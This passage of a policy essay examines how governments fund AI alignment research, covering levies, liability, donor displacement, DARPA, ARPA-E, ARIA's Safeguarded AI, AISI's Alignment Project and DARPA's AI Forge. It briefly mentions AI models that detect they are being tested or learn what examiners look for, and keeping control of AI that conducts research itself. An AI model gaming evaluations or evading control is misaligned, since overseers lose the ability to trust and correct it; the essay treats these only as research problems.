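But a levy only raises money, and someone still has to spend it well. The nuclear fees and the Illinois charge pay for oversight, and the law sets the tasks. Research needs people who can design programmes, judge teams and stop weak projects. The Gas Research Institute had to do this with money from a surcharge, introduced in the 1970s, on natural gas in American interstate pipelines. Federal regulators reviewed its research plans, and the surcharge ended in 2004, after competition made gas companies less willing to support it. A levy on AI companies could instead go to ARIA or another innovation agency. That would change who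 pays for the agency, but an agency would still be needed, and its income would fall if AI companies' sales fell.

Liability, by contrast, leaves companies to decide what research they need. A company that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent it. Current frontier AI laws do little to create this expectation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits under them, although an injured person might still have a claim under ordinary negligence law. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, but its law defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1bn.

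Stronger liability would probably increase safety spending, since its absence was one reason software makers did not buy formal proofs. However, a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Even a company facing full liability would rather copy a rival's safety method than pay to develop one. Liability therefore gives companies a stronger reason to use safety research but does not fully solve the public-good problem.

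A more practical limit of mandatory testing is that a regulator cannot sensibly require a test for dangerous behaviour until a reliable one exists. Someone has to fund the early research before such a requirement is possible.

### Private donors and displacement

Philanthropists have advantages over governments. A foundation can fund people in any country as soon as its staff and donors agree, without defending the choice to a legislature. Business Finland often takes months to decide, and an agency that had to be set up by law would take years to make its first grant. If donors are willing to give well over $1bn to AI safety in 2026, a sceptic may reasonably ask why taxpayers should contribute too.

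Public money could also reduce private donations. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Payne estimated that government grants to American charities reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value. Almost all of the fall came from charities doing less fundraising after they received the grant. At that rate, a £10m public grant to a safety laboratory would leave it only £2.5m better off.

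The figure may not apply to AI safety, where a few large donors provide most of the money and know the organisations well. These donors could respond to a public grant by moving their own money elsewhere. If Coefficient Giving moved its money to another neglected safety project, the field would still gain the full £10m. If it moved the money to global health, the field would gain very little. Public research funding can also attract private donations. Payne (2001), in *Measuring the effect of federal research funding on private donations at research universities*, found that federal grants to American universities increased private giving to them, perhaps because the grants signalled quality. The Alignment Project has also attracted outside contributors, though nobody knows how they would otherwise have used their money.

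Displacement of people is a harder problem. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does government R&D policy mainly benefit scientists and engineers?*, found that increases in US government research spending raised scientists' pay, because the supply of scientists grows slowly. He calculated that estimates ignoring this could overstate the effect of the spending by 30% to 50%. Alignment researchers are even scarcer. If an agency funded a new team of ten and eight came from FAR.AI or Redwood, the field would gain only two researchers, although the agency's accounts would show ten.

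Agencies can reduce this problem by recruiting people from neighbouring fields such as cryptography, formal methods and control engineering. Public money would also add more where philanthropists are weakest, such as testing that requires secret information about weapons, or funding laboratories that want independence from Coefficient. An agency that mainly matched existing grants to existing teams would be much easier to criticise.

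### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research improves the products it was meant to control. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind sought a way to teach AI systems goals that people cannot easily write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better clip in each. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the system trained to earn high scores from that model. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

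OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A technique from alignment research had helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size. ChatGPT, which used a similar technique, appeared later that year and set off a surge of investment in AI.

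In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended the work, arguing that companies would soon have found a way to make language models useful without it, and that having the method early let safety researchers move on to harder problems. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened without the research. The episode shows that a funder can't assume research meant to improve safety will have no other effects.

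Choosing the right measure of success is also difficult. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety tests rose with models' general ability. A programme manager who used one of these tests as a milestone could pay a team for making a model more capable and record the result as safety progress.

A strict additionality test, which limits funding to research that would not otherwise happen, would remove some of the danger. AI companies have the most reason to pay for research that makes their products much better, so a public funder could leave that work to them. Goodfire's work on reducing false statements would therefore be a doubtful candidate for subsidy. Negative results and tests for dangerous abilities would be better candidates. The funder could also require teams to report how a method affects general ability, and prefer projects that improve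 safety much more than they improve general ability.

This would not catch everything, because a theoretical result may turn out to have a commercial use years later, and developers can train their models against a published test. A funder would have to accept that the programme would speed up AI development somewhat. That effect is likely to be small for most evaluation work, since measuring a model does not by itself improve it, but it could outweigh the benefit of research on new training methods.

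### Governments as investors

Josh Lerner, a professor at Harvard Business School, made the best-known case against public investment in young companies in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009). He accepts that government money helped to build Silicon Valley, but argues that for each successful programme there have been many failures. Officials often lack the knowledge to choose well, and well-connected companies get subsidies they do not deserve. One of his examples is BioValley, a biotechnology centre that Malaysia planned at a cost of about $150m, which attracted very few companies.

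Lerner still sees a role for governments. He wants them first to create good conditions for new companies, such as strong university research and suitable laws. They should then require private investors to put in their own money, so that officials don't decide alone what to fund. A programme should be large enough to make a difference but not so large that it drives out private money. It also needs many years to work, and independent evaluators who can recommend closing it.

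Israel's Yozma programme, which began in 1993 with $100m, met most of these conditions. The government invested up to $8m in each of ten venture funds, normally 40% of the total, and private investors supplied the rest. The investors could later buy out the government's share at a price fixed in advance, so they had a strong reason to choose good companies. Israel's venture capital industry grew quickly afterwards.

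Safety research with no commercial return cannot meet Lerner's condition that private investors match public money, because there will be no profits for them to share. An agency could ask philanthropists for matching funds instead, which would at least add a second opinion. But a donor gives up no profit by backing a poor project, so a donor's contribution is weaker evidence of quality than an investor's.

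Lerner's critique also applies less to this research than to ordinary start-ups. When a government backs a software company, taxpayers can compare the government's record with that of private funds, and may find that private funds would have done better. No private fund is competing to pay for open safety research, so public agencies should instead be compared with philanthropists and other research funders, whom Lerner's examples do not cover.

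Lerner's earlier research was more favourable. In *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1999), he found that small American companies that had won federal research awards grew faster over ten years than similar companies that had not. The advantage appeared only in areas with a lot of venture capital, and companies with several awards did no better than those with one. The second result gives safety funders reason to be wary of repeatedly funding the teams that are best at applying.

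### Budgets and missions that change with governments

Safety research may need steady support for a decade, which is longer than most governments last. DARPA's history suggests that a funder can survive for much longer while changing what it pays for. A Nixon-era rule tied defence research to a specific military function. Congress softened the rule after about a year, but DARPA kept its narrower focus until the late 1970s, according to Azoulay and colleagues. In the 1980s it turned to industrial competitiveness and channelled $100m a year in support for American semiconductor companies. It returned to early-stage research in the 1990s.

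Under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, DARPA moved back towards applied military work. The share of its money going to academic researchers fell by half while its total funding stayed constant. A university group working on alignment theory could therefore lose its support even if the agency's budget did not change.

#### ARPA-E and the White House

ARPA-E faced a more direct threat in 2017, when the first Trump administration proposed closing it the following year. But in May 2017 Congress raised the agency's budget for that year by 5% to $306m, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* (2017). A review published that June by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the agency was not failing and did not need reform. Congress kept it open and increased its funding for 2018.

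A change of administration in 2017 disrupted some research funded by ARPA-E, the US energy department's innovation agency. GAO's *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018), an investigation by Congress's auditors, describes how the department's deputy chief of staff verbally told ARPA-E on 6 April 2017 to stop negotiating new awards. The department then reviewed whether ARPA-E's planned funding fitted the new administration's priorities. It approved nearly all of the funding in stages between May and September, but the review affected 68 awards. GAO interviewed ten of the teams, who most often reported delays and difficulty staffing their projects. These interviews cannot show how common the problems were.

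GAO found that the delay did not have to be reported under the law that limits a president's power to withhold money. Separately, it told Congress that the department had withheld $91m of ARPA-E's funds, almost a third of the agency's 2017 budget. GAO linked the withholding to the president's budget proposals for the following year. A battery laboratory might tolerate a delay of a few months, but an alignment team could lose its best researchers to an AI company in that time.

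The second Trump administration has asked for deep cuts without proposing closure.

| Budget year | Administration's request for ARPA-E | Outcome in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Close the agency | About $353m |
| 2026 | $200m | $350m |
| 2027 | $200m | House committee proposed $300m; not final by mid-November 2026 |

The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget by more than half from $460m. Congress instead cut it by $110m. For 2027, the House committee's $300m would leave the agency 35% below its 2025 level. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own energy bill on 12 November. Marcia Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported that Congress had passed a temporary measure funding the government until 11 December.

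Cuts of this kind fall mainly on research. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* keeps ARPA-E's running costs at $40m while cutting project funding by 48%. Running costs would take up 20% of the agency's budget, up from 9% in 2025. The document also describes the agency's mission in terms of reliable power and American energy dominance, although ARPA-E's legal aims include lower greenhouse gas emissions. An administration can therefore redirect an agency considerably without asking Congress to change its legal purpose.

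Uncertainty about an agency's future can harm its work even when its funding arrives. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *ARPA-E Funding Certainty Matters* argues that continuing doubts about ARPA-E's survival undermine its work, while stable support helps it attract talented staff. The centre campaigns for more energy research, but its point is especially relevant to an agency that has to persuade experts to leave good jobs for three years.

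ARPA-E's defenders can point to commercial results. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the agency has provided more than $4.2bn to over 1,700 projects, and that at least 173 companies have formed as a result, raising $15.2bn from private investors. These figures come from a new National Academies review, which urged Congress to keep funding the agency reliably, according to *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). A programme for safety research with no commercial return would have no such figures. Its defenders would have to point to accidents that did not happen, which is much harder in a budget dispute.

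#### Homeland security and AISI

Adopting the ARPA model does not protect an agency whose parent department has different priorities. The United States created the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) in 2002 to find technology for bodies such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, and the founding law authorised a $500m research fund for its first year. William Bonvillian, a former Senate adviser who studies the ARPA model, has argued that HSARPA never received the independence or control over money that it needed. The Department of Homeland Security favoured short-term projects for its own branches, and a reorganisation in 2006 reduced HSARPA's role. HSARPA has no achievement comparable to DARPA's best-known ones. Its history is a reason not to place an AI safety programme inside a ministry that mainly wants help with short-term problems.

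AISI's experience is more encouraging. A Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later, the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute CAISI and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Researchers studying bias had reason to feel abandoned by the British change. But AISI launched the Alignment Project only five months after its renaming, so the narrower remit did not prevent new spending on alignment research.

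#### How much protection the law can give

DARPA and ARIA are in a stronger financial position than ARPA-E. DARPA's budget had grown to about $4bn a year by the mid-2020s, and defence research has supporters in both American parties. In its 2025 spending review, the British government planned to give ARIA roughly £1bn over four years. ARIA's founding Act makes it difficult to abolish the agency suddenly, but a future government could still reduce its grant.

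Funders can protect individual projects more easily than they can protect whole agencies. Congress lets ARPA-E keep project money until the agency spends it, so a cut in one year need not stop work already paid for. A safety programme could go further by committing the full cost of a five-year project at the start and giving the money to an independent trustee, who would release it as the team met its milestones. Ministers would dislike losing the ability to change their minds, and a trustee might keep paying for research that AI progress had made obsolete. But the team could hire people for five years regardless of the result of the next election.

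## Public programmes that already fund alignment research

Britain and the United States already fund alignment research that few customers would buy. ARIA runs Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that began in mid-2024, and AISI runs the Alignment Project. In 2026 DARPA and the NSF launched AI Forge to pay American universities for one-year projects. None of the three has finished, so for now they are better evidence of how agencies design and change such programmes than of whether the research works.

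### Safeguarded AI's first plan

ARIA published the programme's original thesis, a statement of its purpose, in early 2024. Dalrymple, then the programme manager, wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees of safety. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the larger hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

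Suppose an AI system designs a controller for an electricity grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, for instance that the controller must not raise the yearly chance of a blackout by more than one in a million compared with doing nothing. The AI system must then prove that its controller meets the specification, and a small trusted program checks the proof. If the check fails, nobody installs the controller.

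ARIA divided the work among teams that would build the mathematical languages and software, teams that would train AI systems to use them, and teams that would test the results in fields such as energy, telecoms and clinical trials. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theorists at Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, among other places. ARIA asked the theory teams to produce a joint definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation, which a company could not sell. An ARPA-style agency can therefore fund theory when its manager needs the result for something else. One of the projects closest to alignment theory, Vanessa Kosoy's work on the mathematics of learning and AI safety, is now marked as closed, which may mean only that it finished.

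### The £18m award that ARIA cancelled

ARIA planned to spend £18m, almost a third of the budget for its *Safeguarded AI* programme, on a single award for AI training, to go to a non-profit with strong governance and security. According to the programme's funding page, ARIA first offered up to five teams money to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

By November 2025, with applications about to close, Dalrymple thought he would more likely than not choose none of them. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR were consistent with this. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the skills he had planned to pay for. In his interview with ARIA, he said it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop so late until the agency's chief technology officer suggested it.

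The forecast looks right so far. Ten months later, Anthropic announced its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By cancelling the competition, ARIA avoided spending £18m on teaching a model to write proofs. It had still paid for months of preparation, and it cancelled before judging the final plans. But finding out a year into the contract that AI companies had overtaken the winning team would have cost far more.

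ARIA moved the £18m to the languages and software, which it calls tooling. Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as manager. She had worked on the programme since before it began and had effectively been running it with him. Promoting someone who already knew the teams reduced the disruption.

### The move to cybersecurity

In 2026 ARIA cancelled a second funding call, for further trials of the gatekeeper in physical systems such as energy networks, to concentrate on cybersecurity. Teams already working on physical systems could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending the best ones. One of these teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

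ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a different reason for this second cancellation. The original plan allowed for the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, in which case businesses might have wanted a gatekeeper so they could use it safely. Once anyone could use such models through an ordinary chat service, businesses had much less reason to do the extra work of writing specifications and waiting for proofs. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

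Her revised thesis of May 2026 starts from the problem that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. She cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a job estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. The programme now aims to build tools with which large numbers of AI agents can produce software and proofs together, and to use them first on security-critical systems. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, which could protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now send data over the internet that once travelled along dedicated wires. The precedent for this work is DARPA's HACMS programme.

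In a call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify software and one team to attack it. ARIA had not yet named the winners when it opened a further call for builders, for which it accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter. Funded teams work in eight-week sprints, and a central red team attacks each finished system. ARIA expects to support only a few projects through the further call and may make no awards in some quarters. The programme ends in 2027, so a team that joins late will have time for only a handful of sprints.

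### Good stopping and a change of aim

The first cancellation was a good use of an ARPA manager's freedom. Dalrymple acted before ARIA signed the contract, and he asked whether the capabilities would arrive without public money, which is in effect an additionality test. He also kept the programme's aim and changed only the approach.

The second decision changed the programme's aim. The gatekeeper was supposed to govern how powerful AI systems act in the world. A verified firewall protects other systems from attackers, including those who use AI, but it does not make an AI system follow its owner's intentions. Ammann's thesis lists the reliability of AI agents as an open question for the programme. She writes that the benefit of using them depends partly on how well aligned they are, and that her team will keep watching whether alignment methods still work as models improve. The revised programme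 therefore relies on alignment research that others must fund.

ARIA's programme keeps some of its original purpose. It still funds methods for a small group of people to direct and audit the work of many AI agents, which is alignment research by most definitions. It also funds social scientists to study who should decide what risks a specification allows. But ARIA has moved the whole programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

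The change also brings ARIA closer to work that investors will support. ARIA is looking for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the July call favoured teams that could take their results to large-scale use, if necessary by founding a company. Private investors already back software verification at Pramaana Labs. Dalrymple asked of the £18m award whether someone else was about to do the work anyway, and ARIA could reasonably ask the same about its firewall. The case for public money is stronger for the tools, which ARIA wants released as open source by default, than for the applications, which teams may keep proprietary.

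Even the open tools will have commercial uses. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on them, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than ordinary software tests. That should make AI-written code more reliable, but it would also make the models more capable, which is what critics of publicly funded safety research worry about.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is an example of both sensibly abandoning a plan and drifting from the original goal. ARIA explained each change openly, and nothing in its founding Act ties a programme to its first thesis. A government that wants seven years of work on alignment in particular should not assume that an ARPA-style agency will stay with the subject, because an agency free to abandon a plan that no longer makes sense can also choose a different goal.

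### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project lets applicants choose their own approach to two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, although companies had to accept extra terms. AISI also offered regular advice from its own alignment researchers.

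The government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, gave researchers from 30 July to 10 September 2025 to submit an expression of interest. AISI had scheduled one week to sift the submissions, and it received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the strength of the team and how far others could act on the results.

AISI shortlisted 101 proposals. Each shortlisted team worked for about four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped it improve its plan and budget and explain how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals in depth, and a moderation board also considered them. AISI planned to give its decisions between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. It announced the winners publicly in 2026.

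Sixty projects won grants, fewer than 8% of applicants but almost 60% of the shortlist. Most applications therefore failed at the first sift, when AISI knew least about each idea. In the second stage, AISI could shape proposals through the sponsors before reviewers saw them, which made the stage somewhat like an ARPA programme. This help may be particularly useful to newcomers, who might have a useful technique but know little about what alignment researchers need.

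AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the grants. One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system called Scientist AI. The system tracks where its information came from and how trustworthy each source is, so it can separate facts from opinions. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should not pursue goals of its own. People will learn from the exchange only if it reflects how the components reach their answers, which researchers would still have to test.

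Another grant supports the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, who study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour and want to apply this to AI systems. In part of the project, they examine how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also study memory, because the designer of an AI system can make it forget, which an employer cannot do with staff. For instance, a system that could not remember earlier safety tests might have more difficulty learning what its examiners look for. A venture fund is unlikely to pay for this work, and few of the economists' usual funders would regard AI safety as their responsibility.

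AISI funded mathematicians, cognitive scientists and learning theorists as well as alignment researchers, so the Alignment Project probably drew fewer people away from established safety groups than a fund that recruited only alignment researchers would have.

The remaining example is closer to commercial research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a way of training AI models that makes the outcome easier to predict. This could help developers steer a model towards safe behaviour, but the team will also examine whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, AI companies will want the result whether or not it improves safety. None of AISI's five listed criteria for its first sift concerned the risk of making AI more capable.

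#### Whether AISI awarded the whole £27m

AISI has described the £27m in two ways. When it announced the 60 grants, it called the £27m the total funding available, made up of the original £15m and a further £12m from new and existing partners. Its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says the first round awarded more than £27m to more than 60 projects.

The later description is probably more accurate. When AISI announced the first grants, it expected to hold another round and had reason to describe the fund as a whole. The later page describes a completed round and gives a slightly higher project count, which suggests that AISI made a few more awards after the announcement. Dividing £27m among 60 projects gives an average of about £450,000, which also fits the stated range of £50,000 to £1m. AISI has therefore probably committed the £27m, although this may include computing credits as well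 as cash, and some of it may not have been spent yet.

If so, little or nothing remains for a second round. AISI had promised one for the summer of 2026 and, in *Our priority research areas*, told researchers to expect applications to reopen then. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. There are therefore no second-round terms to compare with the first.

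AISI received more than 800 proposals but gave the unsuccessful teams no chance to submit better ones. The lack of another round is also a problem for the economists and mathematicians AISI worked to attract. A researcher can take one grant without leaving an established field, but a young academic who wants to build a career in alignment needs some prospect of another.

The project has so far produced little evidence about its results. AISI's descriptions cover what teams plan to do, and most of the grants are probably less than a year old. A few early papers would not be enough to show whether the money was well spent, especially for theoretical work that may take years to become useful.

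### AI Forge

AI Forge began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on DARPA, with help from CAISI and the NSF, to lead a programme on interpretability, the control of AI systems, and their resistance to deliberate attack. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence bodies, and they agreed on 15 research challenges.

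DARPA's *AI Forge* argues that the government should pay for this research because private industry gives it too little attention. It says that armed forces need AI systems that work reliably in life-or-death situations, often faster than a person can supervise, but that these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff". Matthew Marge, the programme manager, wrote in a slide for his August talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*, that the market will not solve the problem on its own (Marge, 2026).

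The claim does not fit every challenge on the list. Banks and software companies need secure compartments for AI agents and defences against attackers who learn from repeated attempts, and Gray Swan and its competitors already sell related products. The claim is more convincing for methods that estimate the risk of rare catastrophes, or tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. DARPA itself seems to regard the lack of commercial interest as temporary, since it hopes successful projects will encourage AI companies to invest in the same subjects.

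#### From a call to an award

On 1 June 2026, DARPA published the challenges and asked universities what they could contribute. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (DARPA, 2026), described projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3m or more, with several awards each year. For the first round, the programme set a maximum of $1.5m, including salaries and overheads but not computing. Teams request computing separately.

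DARPA received nearly 130 responses and called this evidence of urgent national demand. The figure is less impressive than AISI's 800. DARPA allowed only one response from each institution, and each was a statement of up to eight pages about the whole university's abilities that committed nobody to a project. The total counts universities that would like to be considered, so it doesn't measure how many good ideas they have.

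Each university may submit only one five-page proposal per round, on one challenge, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's online platform. At a university with many AI researchers, administrators must therefore do much of the choosing before DARPA sees any proposals.

Riverside Research, which administers the competition, passes the proposals to a Governing Council. The council picks some teams to present at a pitch day and then chooses the winners. Marge's slides show DARPA as the council's leader and the NSF as co-leader, with AI companies advising and providing access to their models. This gives the programme manager less personal control than DARPA programme managers usually have.

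Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of the working year on the project. Researchers from abroad can take part in other roles, but they need approval before the pitch stage. The programme largely bypasses the non-profits that do much of America's independent alignment research. Redwood Research or FAR.AI, for example, could join only as a university's partner, and only if Riverside approved.

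The openness rules are stricter than in most defence research. DARPA told universities not to respond unless they would share their intellectual property, and it expects winners to use permissive open-source licences, which let anyone reuse and adapt the work. If a project finds a better way to detect that an AI agent is about to fail, a hospital or a foreign government could use it without paying, even though DARPA commissioned it for the military.

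One year is very short for this kind of research. A university may need several months to recruit a junior researcher, and a theorist may spend most of a year finding out that an idea is wrong. The schedule suits teams that already have staff and a working prototype. DARPA also wants universities to sign contracts quickly, and in its request for information it asked whether they had ever done so within 30 days of selection.

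#### A second list before any known award

DARPA plans to revise its challenges every six months, so the list will change about twice during a one-year project. The first list had 15 challenges under three headings. The next version came quickly, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* sets out its nine challenges under four headings. The new heading is assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. It now includes the question of how to check scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, which was previously under interpretability.

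One addition concerns keeping control of AI systems that carry out research by themselves. This central worry in alignment research has become more pressing as AI companies use their models to develop new ones. The revised list gives less prominence to some narrower problems. For example, it has no separate challenge on poisoned training data, although a team might still address this under a broader heading. The page also uses a new name for CAISI, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

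AI Forge does not appear to have announced an award yet. Its platform showed no active projects or published results in August 2026, but proposals were not due until 24 August, according to the grants database Granted AI. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* later described the first round as closed, and the programme promised a new schedule for 23 October. If the council has chosen winners since then, their year-long projects have only just started.

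### How the three programmes compare

| | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £59m in total | £27m in total; £50,000 to £1m per project | $750,000 to $3m or more per project; limit of $1.5m in the first round |
| Speed | Quarterly reviews; eight-week sprints | Eight to ten weeks planned from first deadline to decision | A call about every six months; one-year projects |
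| Who may apply | Universities, companies and non-profits | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | US universities and military academies |
| Who decides | The programme manager, with ARIA's leaders | AISI, using expert reviewers and a moderation board | A Governing Council led by DARPA and the NSF |
| What is released openly | Tools by default; applications may stay proprietary | No general rule in the grant notice | Results, under permissive open-source licences |

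Public funding for alignment research is still small compared with philanthropy. The two British programmes total £86m (about $115m) over several years, while Coefficient Giving gave more than that to technical AI safety in 2025 alone. A growing share of Safeguarded AI's money now pays for cybersecurity.

The Alignment Project was the most open to pure theory. It did not require a product, and it accepted topics that no programme manager had specified in advance. AI Forge has the clearest rule on open release but accepts the narrowest range of applicants. ARIA can commit the most money to a single team and change direction fastest. This flexibility is useful in a fast-moving field, but it can disrupt research that depends on the earlier direction.

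By late 2026, a mathematician at a British university with a promising idea for supervising systems more capable than people could not have applied to any of these programmes. AISI had closed the Alignment Project to applications, ARIA had allocated all its tooling money and was inviting only cybersecurity projects, and AI Forge did not accept British universities as the lead. Public agencies have shown that they can fund such work, but it is not yet clear that they will do so every year.

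### Canada, Australia and smaller British funds

Other governments have mostly joined the British effort. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, backed the Alignment Project from the start, and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later. Two British public funders, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, also support it. In its announcement, AISI gave a figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so it is unclear how much Canada or Australia has paid.

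Joining an existing fund makes sense for a smaller country because its researchers can apply and it doesn't need to recruit scarce experts to run a separate competition. But partners depend on the host's plans. When AISI dropped its summer round, Canadian and Australian researchers lost the same opportunity as British ones.

AISI has run other grant schemes. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5m fund that offered up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Grants this small let AISI try a new researcher or idea at modest risk, but even the largest would cover only 2% of the cost of the £10m testing method discussed earlier.

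## Do agencies choose good projects?

Agencies have to judge research before it is done, and they do so in different ways. ARIA's programme managers choose projects almost alone, AISI combined expert reviewers with a moderation board, and Tekes's officials graded applications themselves.

Supporters of expert discretion say that averaging reviewers' scores weeds out novel ideas. Supporters of peer review reply that a single official can favour friends, or be wrong with nobody to object. Several outside experts are harder to lobby, and rejected applicants can check the decision against the experts' scores.

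### How ARPA-E's managers use reviewers' scores

ARPA-E is an unusually good test because it collects outside reviews of every full proposal but lets its programme managers overrule them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to compare the projects managers chose with those they would have chosen by following the review scores. Both had worked on the official review of ARPA-E, and Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies the agency has funded.

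Goldstein and Kearney collected 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015 for programmes on set topics. An average of three reviewers marked each proposal from 1 to 5 for potential impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and its management plan. Applicants could answer the reviewers' comments. The programme's manager then recommended a list of projects to the agency's director, who nearly always accepted it. The agency selected 31% of the proposals.

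To see how often managers departed from the scores, the researchers worked out a cutoff for each programme. For example, ARPA-E selected nine of the 74 proposals submitted to a 2010 programme on batteries for electric vehicles. If the agency had ranked the proposals by mean score alone, the top nine would have won, so the cutoff is the ninth-highest score. Any winner with a lower score got its grant because of the manager's judgement.

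The researchers then looked at 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015 and had received $393m between them. More than half had scored below the cutoff for their programme. The result was similar when the researchers ranked proposals by their lowest or highest score instead of the mean.

| Proposals ranked by | What this ranking rewards | Completed projects below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
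| Mean score | General approval | 55% |
| Lowest score | Having no strong critic | 52% |
| Highest score | Having at least one enthusiast | 47% |

Managers gave some weight to reviewers' scores. ARPA-E rejected about 69% of proposals, so if managers' choices had been unrelated to the scores, about 69% of the selected projects would have fallen below the cutoff. Within a programme, one more point of mean score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 under strict ranking. Mean score and differences between programmes together explained only 13% of the variation in which proposals were selected.

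A proposal's highest score mattered more to its chances of selection than its lowest. The researchers estimate that a proposal with scores of 2, 3.5 and 5 was roughly 20 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with three scores of 3.5, although both average 3.5. Leaving out proposals with fewer than three reviews makes this preference for disagreement among reviewers statistically uncertain, but strengthens the preference for a high top score. Managers were probably looking for at least one reviewer who thought very highly of the idea, and a bad review from someone else did not put them off.

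Interviews with nine current and former staff suggest other reasons for departing from the scores. Several managers said they ignored the numbers and read the comments. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" did better than others with the same mean score. This was the only one of 15 tested words with such an effect, so it could be chance. Managers also wanted each programme to try several technical approaches. Outside reviewers are badly placed to judge that mix, because half of them reviewed six proposals or fewer.

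On most measures, projects below the cutoff were no less likely than the others to produce a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. The clearest exception was that projects whose lowest score fell below the cutoff were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

This evidence for discretion is weaker than it first appears. With only 165 projects, the margin of error is wide. For publications, the results are consistent with low-scoring projects doing anything from 20 percentage points worse to 9 points better. The measures are also short-term, since the oldest projects had started only six years before the researchers counted their results, and a new energy technology can take decades to spread. Above all, nobody followed the proposals that ARPA-E turned down, so the researchers could not tell whether the high-scoring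 ones would have done better than the projects funded instead. ARPA-E's managers also work closely with the teams they fund, so some low-scoring projects may have succeeded because of that help rather than because the manager had spotted their promise.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

Backing proposals that divide reviewers makes sense if reviewers are biased against novelty. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues gave each of 142 researchers 15 proposals chosen at random from a pool of 150, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. The team measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

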